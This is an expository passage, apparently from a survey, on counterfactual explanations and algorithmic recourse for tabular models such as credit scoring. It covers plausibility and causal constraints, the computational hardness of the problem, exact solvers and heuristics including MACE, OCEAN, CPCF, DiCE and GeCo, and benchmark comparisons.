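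*DCFO* (2025) calls data density a widely accepted proxy for plausibility. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) measures plausibility with an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses each row and then rebuilds it. It tends to rebuild unusual rows poorly, so a large error suggests an implausible counterfactual. In *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026), a learned density signal was more reliable than nearest-neighbour and LOF scores, whose performance varied noticeably between datasets.

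A counterfactual in a dense region may still be hard to reach if few people lie between it and the applicant. Poyiadzi and colleagues' FACE algorithm therefore looks for a path through dense regions:

1. Treat each training row as a point in a network, and link rows that are close together.
2. Remove links that break a rule, such as a step to a lower age.
3. Give each remaining link a length that is greater where data are sparse.
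4. Find the shortest path from the applicant to a row that the model approves with enough confidence and that lies in a dense enough region.

In their experiments, the length of the link between rows i and j was

$$w_{ij}=-\log \hat p\!\left(\frac{x_i+x_j}{2}\right)\,\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

where p̂ is the estimated density, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one approved row is a single step of distance 4 away, across a gap with density 0.01. Another is three steps of distance 2 away, through regions with density 0.3. The direct step has length 4 × 4.6 = 18.4, and the three steps together have length 6 × 1.2 = 7.2, so FACE prefers the row that is farther away.

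Removing the forbidden links is essential because density doesn't depend on the direction of a path. A chain of applicants aged 40, 39 and 38 is just as dense as one aged 38, 39 and 40, even though no applicant can get younger.

Finding a shortest path through a network of training rows is fast, but storing the network may take too much memory. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used an implementation whose memory use grows with the square of the number of rows, so its experiments used only a sample of the data. At 8 bytes per pair, 100,000 rows would take 80 gigabytes. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) instead plans paths over a learned density, so they don't have to step from one training row to another.

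Generative models learn to produce realistic rows directly. Markou and colleagues train a variational autoencoder to generate counterfactuals. Its training objective penalizes rule violations, unnecessary changes and a high local outlier factor (LOF), among other things. Penalties make violations less common but don't rule them out, so someone still has to check the output.

### When one change causes another

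Rules and density treat an altered application as a finished record, but an applicant acts on one thing and other things follow. Karimi and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that approves a loan if

$$\text{salary}+5\times\text{balance}\ge \$225{,}000$$

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000, with the other feature unchanged.

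Now suppose that people save 30 percent of their salary, so that

$$\text{balance}=0.3\times\text{salary}+U$$

where U stands for everything else that affects this person's balance. To predict the effect of a raise, we first work out U from the current record: 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. We then change the salary, keep U the same and recalculate the balance. A salary of $85,000 gives a balance of $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is exactly $225,000. The applicant needs a raise of $10,000, not $25,000.

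Moving an extra $5,000 into the account would also be enough for approval, but it wouldn't raise the applicant's salary, because salary affects the account balance and not the reverse.

Changing one feature can also change others, so following a counterfactual may not produce the intended outcome. In another example from Karimi and colleagues, a farming team moves a rice paddy uphill to improve its yield, but the higher site is colder, so the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features that differ in a nearest counterfactual is generally guaranteed to produce that counterfactual only if those features affect no others. They therefore search for the set of actions that takes the least effort, and judge each set by the record it would produce, including any side effects.

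This requires knowing the causal equations and assuming that no hidden factor affects several features. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) allows unobserved influences such as U to vary, and develops ways to use data on people's outcomes after they act to learn the effects of advice.

Markou and colleagues instead use an algorithm that infers causal links from statistical independence in the training data. Their method then discourages any correlation between features with no direct link. This can conflict with the data, because two features with a shared cause are correlated even if neither affects the other. For example, home ownership and car ownership are correlated if both depend on income.

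### Fewer candidates, harder problems

Constraints can make the search easier by removing candidates. For a linear classifier, making the most helpful changes first still works with fixed features, ranges and one-way changes, because we can skip the forbidden changes. We can also handle separate groups of linked features, like GeCo's, by going through the groups one by one and recording the most points obtainable with one change, two changes and so on. With 60 features, this record has at most 61 entries.

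A plausibility test that covers all the features at once can make the same problem intractable. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) proves that finding the fewest changes for a linear classifier becomes NP-complete if a second linear classifier decides which applications are plausible. The proof uses subset sum, the problem that makes pairs of linear models hard.

For example, suppose four yes-or-no features are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 points, and an applicant has none of them. The bank approves totals of at least 16, and the plausibility test rules out totals above 16 as too good to be true. A plausible approval must therefore total exactly 16, and the only combinations that do are 3 + 13 and 3 + 5 + 8. Adding the highest-scoring features first gives 13 + 8 = 21, which the test rejects.

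The search stays easy when the bank's model and the plausibility check are both decision trees. Attaching a copy of the plausibility tree to every approving leaf of the bank's tree gives a single tree that checks both conditions. If each tree has 64 leaves, the combined tree has at most 4,096.

If the plausibility test is a neural network, however, the problem is NP-complete even when the bank's model is a single decision tree. For example, the tree might reject one applicant and approve everybody else. The closest plausible counterfactual is then the nearest application that the network accepts as plausible, and finding it is as hard as finding a counterfactual for the network. Amir and colleagues point out that detecting unrealistic inputs is often harder than the original prediction and may need a more complex model. A bank that chose a simple model to get exact explanations can lose that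 advantage by adding a sophisticated plausibility test.

Written rules can be just as hard to satisfy. The clause "A or B or C" is equivalent to the rule "if not A and not B, then C", so a list of such rules can encode 3-SAT. Finding any application that obeys the rules can therefore be NP-hard, even if we ignore the bank's model.

### PACE and the value of a better search

Those are worst cases, and a short list of rules may leave only a few dozen candidates. Iakovets and colleagues built PACE for this situation. It uses a logic program to generate applications that obey a set of rules, starting with those that change one feature, and runs the model on each. They tested it on 1,000 people from the Adult Income data. The rules fixed age and sex, and allowed education to move one level, occupation to change only along a list of permitted moves, and weekly hours to change by 5 or 10.

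| Method | Changed the prediction | Features changed | Obeyed the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 24.0% | 1.24 | 100% |
| VCNet-style generative model | 32.5% | 1.37 | 45.2% |
| C-CHVAE-style generative model | 53.1% | 1.53 | 17.1% |
| DiCE | 74.2% | 1.95 | 4.2% |
| Random search | 77.8% | 1.67 | 2.7% |

Random search changed the prediction for three times as many people as PACE did, but it gave only about 2 percent of people a counterfactual that also obeyed the rules. Counterfactuals from the two generative models, which Iakovets and colleagues reimplemented in simplified form, broke the rules less often, but still more than half the time.

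PACE's score is perfect by design, because it searches only candidates that obey the rules. Iakovets and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison on 200 people, in which every method had to obey the same rules, so all the counterfactuals were equally plausible. Random search restricted to permitted applications changed the prediction for 29.5 percent of people, with 1.305 changes on average, exactly the same as PACE. It was also slightly faster, taking 0.066 seconds per person compared with 0.097 for PACE.

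This is unsurprising, because the rules allowed only about 57 applications per person and random search could try 500. The improvement came from the rules, not from the logic program. To see when a systematic search helps, Iakovets and colleagues loosened the rules in steps and limited random search to 80 candidates:

| Average permitted applications | Exhaustive search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
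| 57 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 185 | 41.3% | 38.4% |
| 503 | 60.7% | 54.5% |
| 703 | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| 925 | 82.7% | 76.0% |

The percentages are the shares of people whose prediction changed. The gap grew to 10 points and then narrowed to about 7. Loosening the rules had a much larger effect than changing the search, but it also allowed bigger jumps in education and occupation. Exhaustive search has the further advantage that its failure shows no counterfactual exists, which was the case for 76 percent of people under the original rules.

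Obeying the rules doesn't guarantee sensible advice. PACE's rules allow someone to go from a master's degree back to a bachelor's and, because age is fixed, to gain a degree without getting older. GeCo's example rules would forbid the second change. In an independent check, however, PACE's counterfactuals were closer to the training data than those from an unconstrained search, with average distances to the five nearest training rows of 0.354 and 0.944 respectively.

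### Comparing advice with changes people have made

A region of the data can be dense even if nobody has moved into it from the applicant's current position. Suppose an applicant earns £25,000 and is advised to earn £45,000. Many applicants earn that much, but if similar people's incomes rose by between £2,000 and £5,000 over the past year, the suggested £20,000 rise is far larger than any of theirs.

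Asemota and Hooker measure this with *longitudinal data*, which record the same people at different times. If D_i is the change observed in person i, they compare the proposed change with the s most similar observed ones:

$$L=\min_{|I|=s}\ \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i\in I}\lVert (x'-x)-D_i\rVert$$

With s = 3, the applicant's proposed rise is £16,667 away from the three observed rises on average.

The measure was applied to hospital records with 1,350 features, using a model that predicts acute respiratory failure. The longitudinal data covered the first four hours after admission. When the search could change any feature, 74 percent of the counterfactuals changed a feature that never changed for any patient in the data. Fewer than a third of patients received at least one counterfactual whose changes had all occurred in the data. Restricting the search to vital signs solved this problem, but it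 then found counterfactuals for only 120 of the 229 patients.

On the Adult Income data, they used the measure to guide the search itself. The data have no follow-up records, so they simulated people changing careers, gaining qualifications and getting older. Counterfactuals no longer changed immutable features, as expected, because the simulation never changed them. The share of counterfactuals that achieved the desired prediction fell from 96 to 90 percent for an income threshold of $30,000, and from 93 to 53 percent for $50,000. At the higher threshold, 22 percent of people received no valid counterfactual, up from 2 percent.

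These experiments show that ordinary distance is a poor guide to what can change. They don't test density or causal methods directly, so the objections to those methods are arguments rather than experimental results. Asemota and Hooker point out that density can favour an ethnic majority because it has more rows in the data, and that working out the causal links among dozens or hundreds of features is largely intractable. Even a correct causal model can't predict whether this applicant can get a higher salary, only what would follow if they did. Longitudinal data have a similar limit because they record what happened to people, not what they did on purpose.

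### Advice that survives retraining

An applicant may need a year to follow the advice, and by then the bank may have retrained its model. A *robust* counterfactual must therefore be approved by a whole set of possible models. Artelt and colleagues write this as

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad h'(x')=\text{approve for every } h'\in\Delta H$$

where ΔH contains the models that might replace the current one. For ReLU networks, their survey lists this problem as NP-hard.

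The calculation is simple for a points system. The applicant in the last section had 20 points, needed 50, and could gain 25 from a higher income, 15 from lower debt and 10 from a longer credit history. A higher income and lower debt would together bring the total to 60. If retraining could reduce each gain by up to 6 points, the total in the worst case would be 20 + 19 + 9 = 48, so the applicant would also need the longer credit history, which would raise it to 52.

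But retraining might change the points by more than 6, or drop a feature. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) tested robust methods on four datasets with eight kinds of model change. It found that guarantees for limited parameter changes are a poor guide to what happens after retraining, and that published robustness scores aren't comparable. A method can also score well by producing counterfactuals only for easy cases or by recommending very large changes, so a robustness score is hard to interpret without the share of people who received a counterfactual and the size of the recommended changes.

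*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an alternative for random forests that treats retraining as random and requires the counterfactual to remain valid with high probability. Favoring dense regions can also help. Poyiadzi and colleagues note that classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, especially near a decision boundary. In *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, more counterfactuals were generally valid with a penalty for sparse regions than without one.

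## Searching for counterfactuals with exact solvers and real-time heuristics

Finding the closest counterfactual is NP-hard for most models, but it may be much easier for a particular trained model than in the worst case. A bank can therefore use a *solver*, a general-purpose program that searches for the best solution to a set of equations and rules and proves that no better one exists. The bank can instead use a heuristic, which doesn't provide that proof, usually because it is faster or because the bank can only query its model.

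### Integer programs for linear models

For a linear model, choosing the changes that take the least total effort is the knapsack problem. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) solves it as an *integer program*, a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each permitted new value of a feature has a yes-or-no variable, with a known effort and effect on the score. The program allows at most one new value per feature.

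Take the earlier applicant who needs 25 more points. A higher income gives 25 points for 5 units of effort, lower debt gives 15 for 2, and a longer credit history gives 10 for 2. The integer program is

$$\min\ 5u_I+2u_D+2u_H\quad\text{subject to}\quad 25u_I+15u_D+10u_H\ge 25,\quad u_I,u_D,u_H\in\{0,1\}$$

A solver first lets each variable take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy. The debt change gives the most points per unit of effort, so the solution uses all of it. The other 10 points take 2 more units of effort, for a total of 4. Allowing fractions can't raise the minimum effort, so no set of whole changes takes less than 4 units. Changing debt and history takes exactly 4, so it is optimal.

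Usually the fractional solution leaves a gap. The solver then picks a variable, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and calculates a new bound for each. It discards any branch whose bound is no better than the best solution found so far. This method, called *branch and bound*, still has to explore exponentially many branches in the worst case.

Ustun and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets with 10 to 26 features. On a 2.6 GHz processor, the solver took less than 0.1 seconds to find the best action or prove that none existed. The guarantee applies only to the listed feature values, so a continuous feature such as income needs a fine enough grid.

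To offer an applicant several options, the program excludes the combination of features it just used and runs again. In one case, an applicant could get credit by raising their latest payment from $0 to $790. Another option was a payment of $515 and one more month with a zero balance.

The speed also lets researchers audit a model by solving the problem for everyone it rejects. Ustun and colleagues trained one model on a full dataset and another without anyone under 35, and set both to approve 10 percent of applicants. To get approved, the median young adult had to move at least one feature by 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second.

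### Turning a model into logic

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* introduced MACE, which covers more kinds of model by translating them into logical formulas. For a decision tree, the formula lists the conditions that lead to each leaf. For a ReLU neuron with input z and output a, it is

$$(z\ge 0\ \text{and}\ a=z)\quad\text{or}\quad(z<0\ \text{and}\ a=0)$$

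MACE adds the feasibility rules, the desired outcome and a limit on distance to the formula. It then calls a *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver, which handles formulas that mix logic with arithmetic. The solver either finds an application that satisfies the formula or proves that none exists. MACE repeatedly halves the range of possible distances until it has a counterfactual and a proof that no other is closer by more than a chosen tolerance.

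The paper tested MACE on three datasets with 5 to 14 features, using one 2.6 GHz Xeon processor with 8 GB of memory. These are the shortest and longest mean times across the datasets and three distance measures, with a tolerance of 0.001:

| Model | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.3 s | 10.6 s |
| Decision tree | 4.4 s | 17.6 s |
| Random forest | 8.5 s | 69 s |
| Neural network, two layers of ten neurons | 79 s | 9.5 hours |

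The network has only 20 hidden neurons, but each can be active or inactive, so there are up to about a million activation patterns to consider. MACE used a general-purpose solver, and the paper suggests that techniques from neural network verification could make MACE faster.

### Exact solvers for tree ensembles

Solvers do much better on tree ensembles because a tree only checks which side of a threshold each feature falls on. If all the splits on income are at £20,000, £30,000 or £45,000, incomes of £31,000 and £44,000 always lead to the same leaves, so the solver only has to choose one of four income ranges. An applicant who earns £28,000 would need a rise of just over £2,000 to reach the next range.

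*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) uses this structure in a method called OCEAN, a *mixed-integer program*, which has both whole-number and continuous variables. For each level of each tree, a yes-or-no variable records whether the application goes left or right. A forest of 100 five-level trees needs 500 of these variables, whereas one variable per leaf would require up to 3,200. Constraints keep the trees consistent, so that income can't be above £30,000 in one tree and below £20,000 in another.

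OCEAN took an average of 0.5 to 3 seconds to find an optimal counterfactual, depending on the dataset, in tests on forests of this size and eight datasets with 5 to 57 features. It ran on four threads of an Intel Core i9-9880H processor. MACE took 16 to 41 seconds on four of the datasets and exceeded the 15-minute limit on the others. Even with 500 trees, OCEAN finished within two minutes.

The tests also showed how far from optimal a heuristic can be. Feature tweaking looks for alternative paths through individual trees that might change the forest's decision. On six datasets, it took longer than OCEAN and its counterfactuals were 1.4 to 31.7 times as far away as the closest ones. It found none on the other two datasets.

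*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) replaced the mixed-integer program with *constraint programming*. Its method, CPCF, keeps a list of possible ranges for each feature and repeatedly deletes those that can't be part of a solution. For example, if the applicant's income must stay at £28,000, CPCF deletes the other income ranges and every leaf that requires one of them. Those deletions may then rule out values of other features.

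They compared the solvers on ten datasets, with 250 searches per dataset and eight threads of an AMD EPYC 9654 processor per search. For random forests that average the probabilities from 100 five-level trees, CPCF's median time per dataset ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds, and OCEAN's from 5.8 to 61.9 seconds. These times include building the optimization problem from the forest, which earlier studies usually left out. Without that step, the two methods were about equally fast. A bank that uses the same forest for many applicants could reuse much of the work of building the problem, so CPCF's advantage might be small.

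A third approach, *MaxSAT*, was usually fastest for forests in which each tree casts one vote. A MaxSAT solver must satisfy every clause in one list but may violate clauses in a second list, with a penalty for each violation. Here, the first list describes the forest and the desired decision, and the second penalizes each threshold that a feature crosses. The solver only has to count votes in these forests. When trees output probabilities instead, the formulas become much larger and MaxSAT loses its advantage.

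CPCF and OCEAN can also stop early with a known bound on the error. If the best counterfactual so far is at distance 0.30 and the solver has proved that none is closer than 0.27, that counterfactual is at most about 11 percent farther away than the closest one. CPCF usually found good counterfactuals sooner than OCEAN.

### Following the gradient

Wachter and colleagues' method uses gradient descent instead of a solver. It starts at the applicant's record and repeatedly moves the features in the direction that most quickly reduces the objective, which is the squared gap between the model's output and the desired output y, plus λ times the distance. The method needs the model's gradient, so it works for logistic regression and neural networks but not for decision trees.

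Gradient descent can stop before it reaches an approval. Suppose a bank approves scores of at least 0.5, an applicant scores 0.2, and the score rises by the distance a feature moves. With y = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the total is smallest after a move of 0.2, which gives a score of 0.4 and another rejection. With λ = 0.6 or more, the total is smallest with no move. We can reduce λ or raise y, but we have to check that the result is valid.

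On a neural network, the search can also end at a local minimum, so another starting point may lead to a different counterfactual. Yes-or-no features are also a problem, because the search passes through values between yes and no.

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 counterfactual methods, tested Wachter's method on models that predict a number, with the aim of raising the prediction by 20 percent of the outcome's range. The method missed the target by about 10 percent of the range on average, half the requested rise. A more elaborate method, CEARM, was about as accurate but took nine times as long.

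### Several different answers at once

DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published in 2020, extends Wachter's objective to a set of counterfactuals. It replaces the squared error with a penalty that falls to zero once the model gives the desired decision, so there is no reason to push the score further. It also rewards sets whose members differ from one another. For two counterfactuals at distance s, the reward is

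$$1-\frac{1}{(1+s)^2}$$

DiCE's diversity reward is 0 for two identical counterfactuals, 0.75 for two that are a distance of 1 apart, and 0.94 for two that are 3 apart. The reward rises quickly at first and then levels off, so extreme changes made only to increase diversity add little to it.

DiCE can use gradients when the model has them. Its random and genetic searches need only the model's predictions, so they also work on tree ensembles. Bobek and colleagues point out that users can restrict the range of each feature but cannot impose rules that link features, such as a higher degree requiring a higher age. Kothari and colleagues found that DiCE's searches can also miss counterfactuals that exist.

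### Starting from a real applicant

NICE, by Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, starts from the most similar past applicant who has the desired outcome. It copies that person's values into the rejected application one at a time. At each step, it tries every feature on which the two still differ and keeps the copy that helps most. It stops when the model changes its decision.

In the loan table, suppose the rejected applicant has a long credit history, low income and high debt, and the similar past applicant has a long credit history, high income and low debt. Copying the income alone raises the score from 10 to 30, and copying the debt alone raises it to 40. If NICE first makes the change that raises the score most, it copies the debt and then the income, which brings the score to 80, enough for approval.

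NICE needs past data and the model's predictions, but no gradient. It always finds a counterfactual if the data contain an approved row, because copying all of that row's values into the input reproduces the row. If the input and the row differ in 20 features, NICE needs at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 model runs.

The quality of the counterfactual depends on which row NICE starts from. Suppose a higher income alone would be enough for approval, but the most similar approved person has a low income, low debt, a long history and a guarantor. NICE then cannot suggest the higher income. The copied values, such as another person's age or education, may also be impossible for this applicant. To prevent this, the bank has to exclude unsuitable rows or forbid copying certain values.

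### How GeCo works

Schleich, Zhang and colleagues designed GeCo to work with a database of past applicants, a set of feasibility rules and a model that it can only query. GeCo is a *genetic algorithm*, which keeps a population of candidate counterfactuals, makes new ones by changing and combining them, and discards the worst. It starts with the applicant's record and changes one *feature group* at a time. A group is a single feature or a linked set, such as education and income.

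1. **Prepare the values.** For each group, GeCo lists the values in the database that obey the rules about that group alone.
2. **Make the first changes.** It draws 20 values per group and makes a candidate from each, with common values more likely. With 14 groups, this gives up to 280 candidates, each with one changed group before any repairs.
3. **Keep the fittest.** It runs the model on every candidate and keeps the best 100.
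4. **Mutate.** For each survivor, it draws five new values for every group that has not changed yet.
5. **Combine.** It sorts the survivors by which groups they change and takes the best candidate of each kind. It then merges these candidates in pairs. If one changes age and the other changes education and income, the new candidate changes all three.
6. **Repair broken rules.** Suppose a 22-year-old's new candidate has a higher degree, and the rules require age to rise by more than four years. GeCo replaces the age with one from the database that is at least 27. Repairs follow the order of the rules, which contain no loops, so fixing one rule doesn't break an earlier one.
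7. **Repeat or stop.** It again keeps the best 100. The search ends when the top five are all approved and none of them is new in that generation.

GeCo repairs candidates after both mutation and combination. To rank them, it uses the score

$$\text{score}(x')=\begin{cases}d(x,x') & \text{if approved}\\ d(x,x')+1+\big(1-f(x')\big) & \text{if rejected}\end{cases}$$

where lower is better. The distance is at most 1, so any approved candidate ranks above any rejected one. An approved candidate at distance 0.3 scores 0.3, while a rejected one at distance 0.05 with a model output of 0.45 scores 1.6. Among rejected candidates, the last term favours those that are closer to approval.

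GeCo can miss the closest counterfactual because it samples only a few values per group. Schleich, Zhang and colleagues tested this with artificial models whose closest counterfactuals they knew. GeCo always found a valid counterfactual, even when all 12 adjustable features had to change, and the counterfactual's distance was close to the optimum. Sampling five times as many values narrowed the gap and at most doubled the run time.

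### Storing less and evaluating less

GeCo evaluates tens of thousands of candidates per explanation. Most differ from the applicant in only a few features, so GeCo stores only the features that changed. Candidates that change only age go into a one-column table, and those that change age and income go into a two-column table. On average, this reduced the number of stored values by a factor of 3.3 on a credit dataset with 14 features and by a factor of 60 on the Yelp data, which have 34 features before encoding.

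The second optimization, *partial evaluation*, simplifies the model for each of these tables. If only age varies, the answer to every test on income, debt or history is fixed, so GeCo computes those answers once and is left with a smaller model that tests only age. For a neural network with fully connected layers, GeCo can simplify only the first layer, and the extra work made GeCo slower on the larger of two test networks.

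Together, the two optimizations cut the run time for tree models by a factor of up to 5.2. They work well together because the simplified model can read the small tables without rebuilding each full application. Partial evaluation requires access to the model's code, so the speed-up is smaller when a bank allows only queries.

### GeCo against its rivals in 2021

Schleich, Zhang and colleagues compared GeCo with three existing approaches on 5,000 rejected people from each of the Credit and Adult datasets. Two of these approaches were Google's What-If Tool, which returns the nearest suitable row in the database, and CERTIFAI, another genetic algorithm, which starts from a population of approved applications. The team reimplemented both, partly because CERTIFAI's code wasn't public. The tests ran on a 2.8 GHz Intel Xeon E7-4890 processor.

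| Method | Features changed (Credit) | No answer found (Adult) | Time compared with GeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | 1.27 | 0% | 1 |
| MACE | 3.39 | 0% | 20 times as long |
| CERTIFAI | 3.15 | 2.1% | 5.6 times as long |
| What-If Tool | 3.97 | 2.1% | about the same |

GeCo took less than 0.3 seconds on average, and its counterfactuals were the closest. A heuristic can beat MACE on distance because MACE guarantees the closest counterfactual only to within a tolerance, which was 0.001 here. For one person in the Adult data, GeCo's counterfactual had a capital gain of $4,787, while MACE's had a capital gain of $4,826 and a capital loss of $20. The two answers differ by about 0.0004 on the test's distance scale.

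This tolerance can matter a lot when the closest counterfactual is very near. In MACE's tests on decision trees for the Credit data, reducing the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.00001 made its counterfactuals 96 percent closer than the nearest approved row on average, up from 66 percent. A smaller tolerance might therefore have removed GeCo's lead in distance, though MACE would have taken longer to run. Comparing the number of changed features is also unfair to MACE, because it was minimizing the average size of the changes.

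The comparison also used a single decision tree, because MACE took about 30 minutes per explanation on random forests. Checking every leaf of a single tree finds the closest counterfactual exactly. The comparison left out if–then rules, which the other systems didn't support, so checking the leaves would probably have been exact and faster than GeCo.

For random forests and boosted trees, OCEAN and CPCF are now better choices than GeCo when the bank needs a guarantee of optimality. They solve forests of 100 trees to proven optimality in seconds and accept linear and logical rules. Neither was tested against GeCo, so it isn't known how much closer their counterfactuals are to the original input, or whether GeCo is faster on the same forest. GeCo remains useful when the bank can only query the model, or when the model is a neural network too large for an exact solver.

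### Generators that answer in one pass

A learned generator is a neural network that takes a rejected application and returns an altered one. Like the amortized explainers for Shapley values, it does most of its computation in advance. Its training penalizes large changes, implausible records and alterations that the bank's model still rejects. Markou and colleagues combine seven such penalties in FCx. Gradients must pass through the bank's model during training, so that model must be differentiable or have a differentiable copy.

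GeCo's 2021 tests included an early generator, a variational autoencoder by Mahajan, Tan and Sharma. The GeCo paper calls it DiCE, but it isn't the DiCE method described above. On a neural network, the autoencoder was 15.5 times as fast as GeCo, but it changed 5.3 features on average, and GeCo's counterfactuals were 4.4 times closer to the original inputs. The autoencoder recommended that a 49-year-old woman with a school education become a 54-year-old man with a PhD and a blue-collar job.

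Newer generators produce more realistic records. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic record step by step. The paper compared the model and a distilled version of it with VCNet, C-CHVAE and FACE in tests that included 1,000 attacks from a network security dataset. Both versions had high validity on all the datasets and low outlier scores. They could also generate several counterfactuals per attack, while the three older methods gave one each.

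*PAR* (2026) trains a generator to favour likely records and tests it on the Adult, Credit and Give Me Some Credit data. The generator was fast and produced plausible counterfactuals, but some slower optimization methods found ones that were closer to the original record and made slightly fewer changes. The plausibility scores aren't fully comparable, because *PAR* divides features into ranges and measures its own results on those ranges, while the other methods use the original values.

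Reported validity also depends on the implementation. In Furman and colleagues' benchmark, the generator C-CHVAE almost always changed the prediction, but the simplified version that Iakovets and colleagues tested changed it for only about half of people. The two studies used different models and rules, so we can't tell from either result how well the generator would work at a particular bank.

Preparing a method can take much longer than generating an explanation with it. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* reports that the full pipelines of five methods took between 335 and 882 seconds on home-equity loan data, and the paper's own method took 734. If a generator takes 12 minutes to train and a solver takes 5 seconds per applicant, training saves time only after about 144 applicants.

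A bank can check a generator's answer by running its model once and testing the rules. It could then send only the failures to a solver. This would guarantee valid and feasible advice whenever the solver finishes, but the answers that pass the check might not be the closest.

### What the benchmarks measure

Furman and colleagues tested their 14 methods under the same conditions on 18 datasets, including Adult, German Credit, Lending Club and home-equity loans. They explained logistic regressions and neural networks, but no tree ensembles. No method was best at everything:

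| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CADEX, gradient search with constraints | Closest counterfactuals | Less plausible |
| DiCE | Fewest features changed | Less plausible |
| C-CHVAE, learned generator | Almost always valid, plausible | Farther away than CADEX |
| PPCEF, search guided by a density model | Almost always valid, plausible | Farther away than CADEX |
| SACE, based on past cases | Stays close to real data | Much larger changes |
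| CEGP, search guided by typical examples | Few features changed | Slowest |

Average computation times for these methods ranged from 11.7 seconds for C-CHVAE to 474 seconds for CEGP. The benchmark doesn't report its hardware, so the times are useful only for comparing the methods with one another. PPCEF has an advantage on plausibility because the benchmark measures plausibility with a normalizing flow, a kind of density model, and PPCEF uses a flow to guide its search. Two of the benchmark's authors also helped develop PPCEF.

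The benchmark included methods that save time by giving many people the same advice. AReS looks for one set of changes for the whole population, which worked for only 17 percent of people in the Adult dataset. GLANCE gives each group separate advice, which was almost always valid, but members far from the centre of their group could end up with implausible records.

For tree ensembles, Khouna and colleagues measured how much time a plausibility constraint adds. They used an *isolation forest*, which separates data points with random splits and treats a point as an outlier if a few splits are enough to isolate it. The constraint excluded any record more unusual than the most typical 90 percent of the data. These are CPCF's median times on four datasets, again for forests of 100 trees with five levels:

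| Dataset | Plausible without the constraint | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 96% | 4.6 s | 10.9 s |
| Credit | 70% | 3.1 s | 12.9 s |
| Seeds | 18% | 1.6 s | 18.5 s |
| Spambase | 50% | 11.6 s | 43.4 s |

Every counterfactual found with the constraint was plausible by this measure, as the constraint guarantees, but some might be implausible by another measure. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* warns against treating isolation forests or local outlier factors as a gold standard.

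Constraints can also increase the distance. In Parmentier and Vidal's tests, requiring plausibility raised the average distance from 0.03 to 0.56 on Credit and from 0.21 to 0.40 on Adult, but left it at 0.02 on Spambase. For a random forest on the Adult data, 20 percent of MACE's closest counterfactuals changed the person's age, and forbidding that one change doubled the average distance for those people. Parmentier and Vidal don't consider the extra distance a loss, because a nearby but misleading target may not help the applicant and could leave them worse off.
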